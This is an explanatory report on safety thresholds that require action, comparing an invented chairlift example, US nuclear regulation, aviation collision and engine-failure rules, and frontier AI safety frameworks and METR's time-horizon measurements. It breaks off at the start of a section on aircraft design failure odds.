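# Safety thresholds that trigger required actions in nuclear power, aviation, medicine and AI

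## What makes a threshold more than a number to watch?

A safety threshold is a value of some measurement at which someone must take a specific action, with both the value and the action decided in advance. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have used such thresholds for decades, and AI companies have adopted them since late 2023. A reactor shuts down when a reading leaves its permitted range. A committee stops a drug trial when too many patients come to harm. An AI company adds safeguards to a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

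Most safety measurements are *informational metrics*, which people collect or publish without anyone being required to act at a particular value. A *trigger threshold* is a value fixed in advance at which a named party must take a stated action, called the *required action*. Both can come from the same instrument in the same unit, so the only way to tell them apart is to check whether a rule ties the value to an action.

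### The parts of a trigger threshold

In an invented example, a ski resort runs a chairlift with a wind gauge on its highest tower. The resort shows the wind speed on its website, where skiers and lift staff can see it and decide for themselves how to respond. At this stage the wind speed is an informational metric, whether it is 10 km/h or 90 km/h.

Suppose the manager paints a red line on the staff's dial at 60 km/h. Staff may watch the needle more nervously, but an operator who keeps loading passengers at 65 has broken no rule. The number becomes a trigger when the manager writes a rule that at 60 the operator on shift must stop loading and run the lift until the last chair is empty.

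The rule is still incomplete. An operator facing a long queue can wait for a lull between gusts, or go by the gauge in the sheltered valley station, so the manager specifies that the operator must use the strongest gust of the past ten minutes at the top tower. "Stop loading" also allows the operator to stop after the lunchtime rush, so the manager sets a deadline of two minutes. Naming the operator matters too, because if the duty fell on "the resort", the operator and the manager might each wait for the other to act.

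The rule also needs an independent check, because otherwise nobody outside the resort would learn whether the staff follow it. A state inspector who compares the gauge's log with the lift's log every month will notice a breach. Finally, the rule needs a route for exceptions, such as written permission from the manager, because if fire breaks out in the summit restaurant, the lift may be the safest way down even in a 65 km/h wind. A *waiver* is permission not to take a required action even though the measurement has crossed the threshold.

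The finished rule has eight parts: the quantity measured, the rule for measuring it, the value, the required action, the deadline, the party who must act, the party who checks and the route for exceptions. Without the required action, the wind speed is again just a number to watch, however carefully the resort measures it. Removing the deadline or the inspector would leave a duty in place, but make it easy to avoid.

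The resort measures wind speed as a *proxy* for the risk that a chair will swing into a tower. The proxy is imperfect, since a crosswind of 50 km/h may swing the chairs more than a wind of 70 km/h along the line. If engineers expect chairs to strike towers at 80 km/h, the 20 km/h between the trigger and that speed is the *margin*, which has to allow for errors in the gauge and the minutes it takes to empty the lift. Lowering the trigger widens the margin and reduces *misses*, when the lift keeps running in dangerous conditions, but it causes more *false alarms*, when the lift stops although nothing would have happened. Raising it does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better measurement.

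### What follows a crossing

Two rules with the same threshold value can lead to completely different responses. At one extreme, the response is automatic. The lift's controller could stop the loading gate at 60 km/h, much as a reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator. Because this leaves no room for hesitation or judgment, it requires a reliable measurement and a state that is known to be safe. Halting the lift may not be safe if it leaves passengers hanging in a gale.

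Often a person must act, as the operator does in the example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the simplest version for AI, in which a company whose estimate of the risk from a new model exceeds the limit may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

A softer rule requires only a review when the threshold is crossed and leaves the outcome open. At 60 km/h, the operator phones the manager and the two of them decide. Koessler and colleagues list similar possible consequences for AI, including notifying the board of directors or a regulator, either of whom might hold a veto, and running an extra round of in-depth tests, perhaps with outside testers.

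An even weaker requirement is a duty to explain in public why nothing was done. The lift keeps running, and the resort has to post its reasons by evening. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a similar clause for AI in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Under that clause, OpenAI could relax its own required safeguards after a competitor had released a comparable model without them, provided that OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly.

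Koessler and colleagues make a related distinction between thresholds that *determine* a decision and thresholds that *inform* it as one consideration among several. A threshold that triggers an automatic stop is the first kind, and one that triggers a compulsory review or explanation is the second. The compulsory kind still does more than an informational metric, because skipping the required review or explanation breaks a rule.

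Organisations can also use thresholds in sequence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI companies typically use two. When a model first reaches a worrying ability, the company assesses it more closely and strengthens basic protections. It then uses a separate test to decide whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is fit for release or further training. The resort could do the same by sending the manager up to the tower at 45 km/h and stopping the lift at 60.

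### Why bind oneself in advance?

There are reasons to hold a ski lift operator to a fixed wind limit, even if twenty years of experience may well make the operator a better judge of the wind. The plainest reason is that a gust leaves no time for a meeting. In AI, the slow part is preparing the response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that protections against biological or advanced cyber misuse may need substantial money and lead time, so developers and regulators have to know what crossing a threshold will require well before it happens.

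People also face pressure in the moment. With three hundred people in the queue, 65 km/h starts to look acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about companies, which have strong incentives to argue that a level of risk is tolerable once they have seen the estimate. Fixing the criterion before anyone sees the estimate removes that argument. It also ties the estimate to a decision, so that people cannot simply ignore a worrying result.

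The same arrangement also makes operators accountable, because an inspector can compare two logs with a written limit. Without the limit, the inspector can only argue about whether the operator acted reasonably. The Frontier Model Forum warns that decisions about safeguards may also become more ad hoc without such limits.

When a threshold requires an action, the operator can no longer use judgment to decide whether to take it. The person who wrote the rule may not have foreseen a fire that starts months later. Waivers help, but a waiver broad enough to cover every unforeseen case also lets pressure from people waiting influence the decision again. A threshold can also be wrong from the start or become outdated as technology changes, and people then bear the burden of following it without any benefit.

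Making a threshold binding also shifts pressure from the limit to the measurement. An impatient manager who would have argued that 65 km/h is safe now argues that the gauge reads high. Koessler and colleagues concede that their own proposal, a limit on estimated risk, gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertain methods let it do so "with an added veneer of plausibility". Their remedies include using outside assessors and splitting an estimate into steps judged by different people. One person might judge how much a model helps an attacker obtain a pathogen and another how much it helps the attacker release it, so that neither controls the total.

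Much therefore depends on whether the measurement or the person's judgment is easier to distort. Logged readings from a wind gauge are hard to distort, so on most days a fixed wind limit will be more reliable than a hurried operator's judgment. An estimate of the chance that a chatbot contributes to a biological attack is much easier to distort, and Koessler and colleagues conclude that limits on such estimates should, for now, inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible given the current state of the estimates, but it gives up some of the protection against wishful reasoning that was a main reason for having a limit.

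### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The AI debate concerns *frontier models*, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and *safety frameworks*, the published policies in which companies state which risks they test for and what they will do about them.

A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that such a limit might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. US aviation guidance contains a real limit of this kind, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold addresses the harm itself, allows different dangers to be measured in the same unit, and lets a company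 choose the cheapest safeguard that works. But the risk from AI is hard to estimate because there are few past accidents to count and researchers understand poorly why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers.

A *capability threshold* is a limit defined by what a model can do, such as significantly helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testers can assess such an ability far more reliably than they can estimate the probability of an attack. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to catastrophe and gave little weight to how likely that was, which can lead them to set the limit too low.

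A *compute threshold* is a limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the total early in development. But compute is only loosely linked to harm, through the tendency of more computation to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds notes that better algorithms now yield strong models from less computation, so a compute limit can miss a small dangerous model and flag a large harmless one. Both the brief and Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

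Koessler and colleagues want companies to start with a risk threshold, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the working trigger. A ski resort would do the same if it first decided what chance of injury it could tolerate and then had engineers work out the corresponding wind speed, because operators need a figure they can read off a dial.

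### A famous number with no duty attached

The best-known measurement of AI progress is probably the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

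P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so the model works alone for much less than two hours. Its success rate also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff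 found none of the results useful, although newer models came closer to being useful than those of a year earlier.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and were becoming harder to measure. The trend is quoted constantly, and one commentator has called METR's graph "the most important chart in the world". But in the terms of the chairlift, METR has a quantity and a careful rule for measuring it but no red line, because it attaches no duty to any value on the graph. It also does not commit to measuring every important model.

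It would be hard to set a threshold based on time horizon, such as a rule requiring extra safeguards at three hours. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed its testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5 would have crossed the three-hour line without any change to the model. Both GPT-5 estimates also had uncertainty ranges that included three hours, so a company could have argued that the model was on either side of the line.

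The human completion times used in the measurement are also uncertain. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which is a problem if the dangerous values are the high ones.

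The estimated speed of the trend is more robust than its estimated level. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although METR's change of tasks had shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. Pace can serve as a trigger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework that is met when the pace of capability progress doubles and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause.

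Even when numbers are published and verified by outsiders, they remain informational until some value of them obliges someone to act. This applies to the figures published in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents and where computing power goes. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures.

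In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed taking that further step with *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, and welcomed shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit and still make its model considerably more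 capable.

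## What must a nuclear plant do when it crosses a limit?

US nuclear plants operate under two sets of thresholds that trigger action. Each plant's operating licence sets limits on its equipment, such as how high the pressure in the reactor may rise or how long a backup generator may stay broken. The second set belongs to the Reactor Oversight Process, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has used since 2000 to decide how closely to supervise each plant. Crossing a licence limit can require action within seconds, while the oversight process relies mainly on quarterly data.

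### Limits in the operating licence

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires every licence to include technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the company may run the plant. The most serious are *safety limits*, which cap quantities like pressure or temperature to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and wait for its permission before restarting.

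A plant should never cross a safety limit, because the same regulation requires automatic protection settings that act earlier. In an invented but realistic example, the cooling water normally runs at 155 bar, the protection system acts at 165 bar and the safety limit is 190 bar. That leaves a margin of 25 bar for sensor errors and for any rise in pressure before the system reacts.

At 165 bar the system triggers a rapid shutdown, called a *reactor trip* or *scram*. In a common design, four sensors measure the same pressure and the system acts when any two of them read too high, so a single faulty sensor can neither shut down the plant nor prevent a shutdown. The system then cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. Operators can also scram the reactor by hand.

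A scram makes the reactor safer, but the fuel still produces heat from radioactive decay, and pumps must carry that heat away for a long time afterwards. The pumps need electricity, so most plants have emergency diesel generators in case the grid fails.

The licence also specifies the minimum equipment that must be in working order, in rules called *limiting conditions for operation*. When a plant falls short of one, the company must either shut down or follow a remedy written into the licence, usually within a stated *completion time*. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, and its licence allows 72 hours to repair one of them. (The times in this example are illustrative, and real ones differ between plants.)

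At 8 a.m. on Monday the staff find that one generator will not start. The reactor keeps running at full power because the grid and the second generator are still available. By 9 a.m. the operators must confirm that the power lines from the grid are sound, and then check them again every eight hours. By Tuesday morning they must show that the second generator does not have the same fault, if necessary by starting it. If the second generator fails too, they have two hours to get either one working.

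The 72 hours end at 8 a.m. on Thursday. If the generator is still out of service then, the company must stop the chain reaction within 6 hours, by 2 p.m., and cool the water in the reactor to below its normal boiling point within 36 hours, by 8 p.m. on Friday. If the mechanics finish the repair at noon on Thursday, the operators can call off the shutdown.

The 72 hours are a compromise between two risks. A power cut would be more dangerous while the generator is broken, but a hurried shutdown disturbs the plant and leaves it relying on outside power for cooling. NRC inspectors based at the plant can check the records, and in special cases the NRC can agree not to enforce the limit.

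### Replacing the watch list

A plant can meet all these deadlines and still be getting worse. If pumps and generators keep breaking down but mechanics always repair them in hour 70, the completion times don't require anyone to find out why. The NRC therefore also assesses how well each company runs its plant.

Before 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed plants through the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. It graded each plant every 18 to 24 months in a handful of broad categories and put problem plants on a watch list. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long followed nuclear safety, described the system's faults in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a January 2011 review. Being on the watch list did not ensure improvement. For example, the Dresden plant in Illinois was on it for eight of the system's last ten years. NRC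 staff acknowledge in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that people saw the old system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency.

The old system also didn't firmly link each level of performance to a particular response. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, the agency relied heavily on fines, which often came long after the violation and cost a company much less than the repairs. It now reserves fines mainly for offences such as punishing workers who raise safety concerns or deliberately misreporting data. For most other problems, it follows a published table of responses, which it introduced in April 2000 after trials at eight plants.

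### How a plant gets its colours

The Reactor Oversight Process covers seven areas of safety and security, which the NRC calls *cornerstones*. One is preventing events that could start an accident, and another is keeping the systems that would control an accident ready to work. The NRC uses two kinds of evidence. *Performance indicators* are figures that companies report every quarter, such as the number of scrams, the leakage of cooling water and the results of emergency drills. *Inspection findings* are faults in how a company runs its plant, and the NRC assesses how much each one matters for safety.

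Each indicator and finding receives a colour, and the NRC sets the boundaries between colours largely by the effect on risk. For findings, Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. Until 2026, White and Yellow had stronger labels, "low to moderate" and "substantial" respectively.

The scram indicator shows how a colour follows from a number. It counts unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours in which the reactor was *critical*, meaning that it sustained a chain reaction:

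scram rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / critical hours

Since 7,000 hours is about 80% of a year, the rate is roughly the number of scrams in a year of ordinary running. Dividing by critical hours stops a plant from looking good merely because its reactor was off for months. A reactor with four unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5. If White begins above 3.0, Yellow above 6.0 and Red above 25.0, this reactor is White. With three scrams, it would have been Green, at 2.6. It would need seven scrams to become Yellow and 29 to become Red, so this indicator mostly separates Green from White. Manual scrams count as much as automatic ones, which could give an operator a reason to hesitate before shutting down the reactor manually.

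If a White indicator returns to Green before the NRC has completed its follow-up inspection, the agency opens a White finding in its place, so a company cannot avoid the consequences by waiting for a better quarter. If one underlying fault produces both a White indicator and a White finding, the NRC counts it only once.

### The five columns of the Action Matrix

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to combine the colours and place each plant in one of five columns. The summary below uses the 14 May 2026 version, from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

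| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Everything is Green, apart from any White findings that the company identified itself | Carries out the normal "baseline" inspections |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other White inputs | Adds an inspection of the company's analysis of the causes, and discusses the corrections with the company |
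| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow input | Adds a more thorough inspection, with its own assessment of how far the problem extends; a regional head meets senior managers |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Adds its broadest inspection, including safety culture; records the company's commitments in a formal letter; considers further orders, up to a shutdown |
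| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | Orders the plant to shut down |

In every column, the company must find and correct the causes of its problems. In Column 4, the NRC also expects it to commission an outside assessment of its safety culture and to meet the agency's commissioners, normally within six months.

Much of the matrix binds the regulator. When a company reports a White scram rate, the reactor may keep running, but the NRC must send inspectors. This removes some of the discretion that made the watch list unpredictable. If NRC staff want to deviate from the matrix, their most senior official must approve the deviation and inform the commissioners.

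The rules leave more room for judgment as problems become more serious. In Column 4, the only formal regulatory action the NRC must take is the letter recording the company's commitments. Stronger measures, such as a shutdown order, are optional. A plant enters Column 5 when the NRC judges its performance unacceptable, not when it reaches a set count of colours. Reasons can include repeated serious violations or managers' continued failure to fix known problems. The numbers in the matrix therefore determine how much a plant is inspected, but people at the NRC decide whether poor overall performance should close it. Under the licence limits, however, a high pressure reading or an expired repair deadline can stop the reactor no matter how well the company has performed.

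A plant whose numbers improve still stays in its column until inspectors are satisfied with the corrections. To leave Column 4, it must also carry out the commitments in the letter, even if the original findings have been closed.

### Where plants have ended up

During the first ten years, an average of 80 reactors were in Column 1 in any quarter, 17 in Column 2, four in Column 3, two in Column 4 and none in Column 5, according to UCS. The 2025 ratings were much better, with 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 and five in Column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The five were Hope Creek, South Texas Project Unit 2, Summer and the two reactors at Watts Bar (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). Between 2016 and mid-2025, only two plants entered Column 3.

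UCS objected that some plants took far too long to recover, and concluded that the new system, like the old one, was failing to bring about prompt repairs. Twenty reactors spent at least 40% of the first decade outside Column 1, and Oconee Unit 1 in South Carolina spent 67.5% of it there, or almost seven years. That is too long for a system meant to correct small problems early, although the figure sounds worse than it is. A single White finding can put a reactor in Column 2, and on average only six of the 23 reactors outside Column 1 were in Columns 3 and 4.

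UCS also described a success at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. When the plant's ratings began to slip, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. Further inspections found more such events, and the plant moved to Column 3 and then Column 4. The owner replaced the senior managers, and their successors reversed the decline.

UCS also made a more damaging charge, that the NRC sometimes chose colours to suit its supply of inspectors. The US Government Accountability Office had found in 2006 that indicators were Green more than 99% of the time, so inspection findings decided almost every move between columns. The NRC decides the colour of those findings and when to issue and close them. UCS said that agency insiders had described a case in which staff recommended a Yellow finding but managers, who had no inspectors to spare, made it Green. It also noted that the NRC's four regions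 averaged five or six reactors each outside Column 1, and suspected that this was as many as a region could handle.

UCS itself called this evidence circumstantial and anecdotal, and the regional pattern is weak support. The four regions had 21 to 32 reactors each, and 19% to 25% of the reactors in each region were outside Column 1. Similar plants under fair inspection could produce the same result. The insiders' accounts are more worrying, but no one can check them without knowing the plants and the people involved. UCS judged that the decade had "more good than bad", although the NRC had rated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio highly just before workers found a large hole in the lid of its reactor.

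The NRC's rules partly answer the complaint about slow recovery. The agency deliberately keeps plants in Column 4 because real improvement typically takes more than several quarters and it wants proof before reducing its oversight. That does not explain long stays in Column 2. The agency has also conceded part of the complaint about subjectivity. Its staff found that the number of Green findings differed widely between regions, most of all in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but in 2026 staff still considered the questions for screening out minor faults open to subjective interpretation. They consider findings of the more serious colours more consistent because those go through a higher level of review. *The 25th Anniversary of the ROP and How Nuclear has Changed*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, is more positive and praises the process as a clear way to combine inspection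 results with objective indicators.

### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The next month its staff proposed new rules for the Action Matrix in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). The commissioners approved them in January 2026 in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five had each approved only parts of the package. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) added the new rules to the inspection manual on 14 May.

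The main change affects plants with several White findings. Under the October 2024 version of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a plant with three White findings at once, all about its emergency systems, moved to Column 3 and received the more thorough inspection. Now it stays in Column 2, however many White findings it has. If the company found all three faults itself, the plant stays in Column 1, although inspectors still review the corrections.

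The staff argued that each White finding should get a response in proportion to its own risk, and that companies deserve credit for finding their own faults. They added that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating Whites since 2015. But removing a rule that had sent no plant to Column 3 in ten years saves few inspections, so this is a weaker reason for the change than it seems. The rule was useful for catching a plant that declined through many small faults, and the staff admitted that such a plant might now stay in Column 2 "longer than appropriate". They noted that the NRC could still deviate from the matrix to inspect the plant more closely, but that brings back the discretion that the matrix was meant to limit.

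The 2026 criteria for Column 4 also drop a time limit, although the column's name still includes the word "Repetitive". Under the 2024 rules, a plant moved to Column 4 if it had a White input and a Yellow input that had stayed open for more than five consecutive quarters. That rule dealt directly with the slow recoveries that UCS criticised.

In March 2026 the commissioners approved cuts to the baseline inspections that every plant receives. Together with savings from 2025 and changes then proposed for security inspections, the cuts reduce inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site had needed 2,012 hours a year, so a 38% cut would leave about 1,250. At least two resident inspectors will remain at each site. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that the changes "right-size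 our oversight program".

Some of the cuts affect how the NRC checks companies' own reports and repairs. The staff recommended ending the separate inspection that verifies performance indicators and moving its main elements into other inspections, saying that it had found few violations and that very few of these had changed a plant's column. A team inspection of how well each company finds and fixes its problems now takes place every three years instead of every two, with two fewer inspectors. The commissioners had rejected the longer interval in 2023. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that in April they also approved a plan for companies to lead the mock attacks that test plant security, with the NRC observing.

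In June 2025, NRC staff planned to build better indicators before reducing inspections in the areas those indicators would cover. By February 2026 they had dropped the wholesale revision of the indicators, after companies told them that the NRC already had access to enough plant data. The inspection cuts went ahead, and the staff planned to review the existing indicators one at a time.

The case for fewer inspections is based on a real improvement in safety. The staff calculated that the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Scrams since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The staff also cite a fall of about 70% in findings worse than Green, but the number of findings depends partly on how thoroughly inspectors look and where the NRC sets its thresholds. Green findings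 reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose afterwards. Scrams are better evidence, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is there. But four of the twenty reactors on UCS's list of poor performers have since closed, which would have improved the average without any change at the remaining plants.

Warning thresholds can also become so high that they seldom trigger a response. The NRC looks for plants where many findings share a weakness, such as human error. In 2015 it raised one threshold for such a pattern from four related findings in a year to six. Plants crossed the thresholds 18 times in the following decade. They would have crossed the old threshold 89 times, though about half of those crossings would have lasted only one assessment period. An NRC review in 2023 found that plants with such a pattern were at least twice as likely as others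 to leave Column 1 within the next year. The 2026 manual dropped the six-finding test and kept only broader ones, such as 20 findings related to human performance in a year. The commissioners have told the staff to reconsider these thresholds.

They have also ordered a review of the combined effect of all the changes, with a target date of December 2028. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 25 March, allows the staff to adjust the inspections again if they see "a significant decline in safety performance", but sets no numerical threshold for such a decline.

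## Which aviation numbers force action, and which only inform?

Aviation has triggers on very different timescales. Pilots have seconds to act on a collision warning, while airlines have 30 days to report a high rate of engine failures. Regulators won't approve a design to carry passengers if it looks too likely to fail. Airlines also collect a great deal of flight data to which regulators have deliberately attached no penalties. When a number is alarming but no rule requires a specific response, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to decide what to do. It faced that decision in 2018, when its engineers projected more than 15 fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

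### Seconds from a collision

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and height. It then estimates how long the crew has left:

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Suppose two jets at cruising height fly towards each other at a combined 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At 12 miles apart, with 48 seconds left, each crew hears "Traffic, traffic". After this *traffic advisory*, the pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre. At 8.75 miles, with 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb, which the pilots must follow. The two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

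At lower altitudes, where aircraft normally fly closer together, the times fall to as little as 20 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 for a resolution advisory, according to FAA training slides. A time threshold alone would miss aircraft that approach each other slowly. Two aircraft a mile apart and closing at 36 knots would take 100 seconds to meet, so TCAS also uses a distance threshold, which is up to 1.1 miles for a resolution advisory. To limit false alarms, it applies similar tests to height and gives no alert if the aircraft will pass far enough apart.

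Until 2003, international rules did not make clear what pilots should do if a TCAS command conflicted with an air traffic controller's instruction. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren, and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. In Zurich, a single controller was covering two workstations while maintenance had disabled part of the warning equipment. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev and a command to descend to the cargo jet. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction, and the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

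The controller could not see the TCAS instructions to the crews. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above those from TCAS. Conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller had also nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in 2001. Since November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, has required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

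The rule has to be strict because TCAS sends the two aircraft in opposite directions, so a pilot who overrules it may fly into the path of one who obeys. Some crews still respond slowly. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA attributes this partly to pilots' reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and to "fear of later FAA scrutiny". The FAA also warns that a crew that ignores an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

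### Engine failures far from an airport

When a twin-engine airliner loses an engine, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. US rules normally require these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. Airlines that want to exceed that limit to fly more direct routes across oceans need approval for *extended operations*, or ETOPS. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and now approves longer diversions.

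The permitted engine failure rate is lower for longer diversions because the remaining engine has more time to fail. The rate is the number of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the past 12 months. The Code of Federal Regulations sets limits for the world fleet of each combination of aircraft and engine, and manufacturers must work to keep the fleet within them. Its section *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets separate, mostly higher limits for each airline's own fleet.

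| Approved diversion time | World-fleet limit | Airline's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once airlines have made the required corrections | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(Flights of up to 207 minutes in the North Pacific come under the 180-minute limits.)

An airline must report every engine shutdown within 96 hours and investigate the cause, even if its shutdown rate is low. If the rate exceeds the airline's limit, it must also review its whole operation for shared causes, such as a mistake its mechanics make on every engine. It has 30 days to send the FAA a report of the investigation and any corrections.

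Crossing the limit does not by itself stop the flights. The FAA promised in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) not to revoke an approval solely because of a high rate, and used two fleets to show how one shutdown can give a small airline a high rate. An airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, can have seven shutdowns a year and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. With ten aircraft, a single shutdown produces a rate of 0.014. That is still below the airline's own limit of 0.02 for the longest diversions, but with six aircraft the rate would be 0.023, which is above it. The shutdown also stays in the average for a year, however quickly the airline fixes the cause.

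A compulsory review suits such a noisy measurement because reviewers can distinguish bad luck from poor maintenance. If the FAA finds a systemic problem, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval. The agency also monitors the rate for each aircraft type across the world fleet. When a rate is too high, it asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order corrections or withdraw the type's approval.

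Airlines and the FAA have also argued over what counts as a shutdown. Continental and United worried that the definition proposed in 2003 would include events in which the crew never shut the engine down. The FAA agreed not to count cases in which the engine's controls restart it automatically. It does count a pilot switching the engine off and on again, however briefly, but not an engine that keeps running without producing useful thrust, even for the rest of the flight. The shutdown rate is therefore an imperfect proxy for the danger of losing power over an ocean.

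Engines have become much more reliable under these rules. Before ETOPS, the FAA considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, and by 2007 rates were 0.01 or lower. The agency attributes much of the improvement to better designs and aggressive maintenance aimed at staying within the limits. Engines on larger aircraft also improved, although the limits did not cover them. The FAA thinks they benefited from the ETOPS work, but general progress in engine design would have had the same effect.

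### Failure odds for a new design

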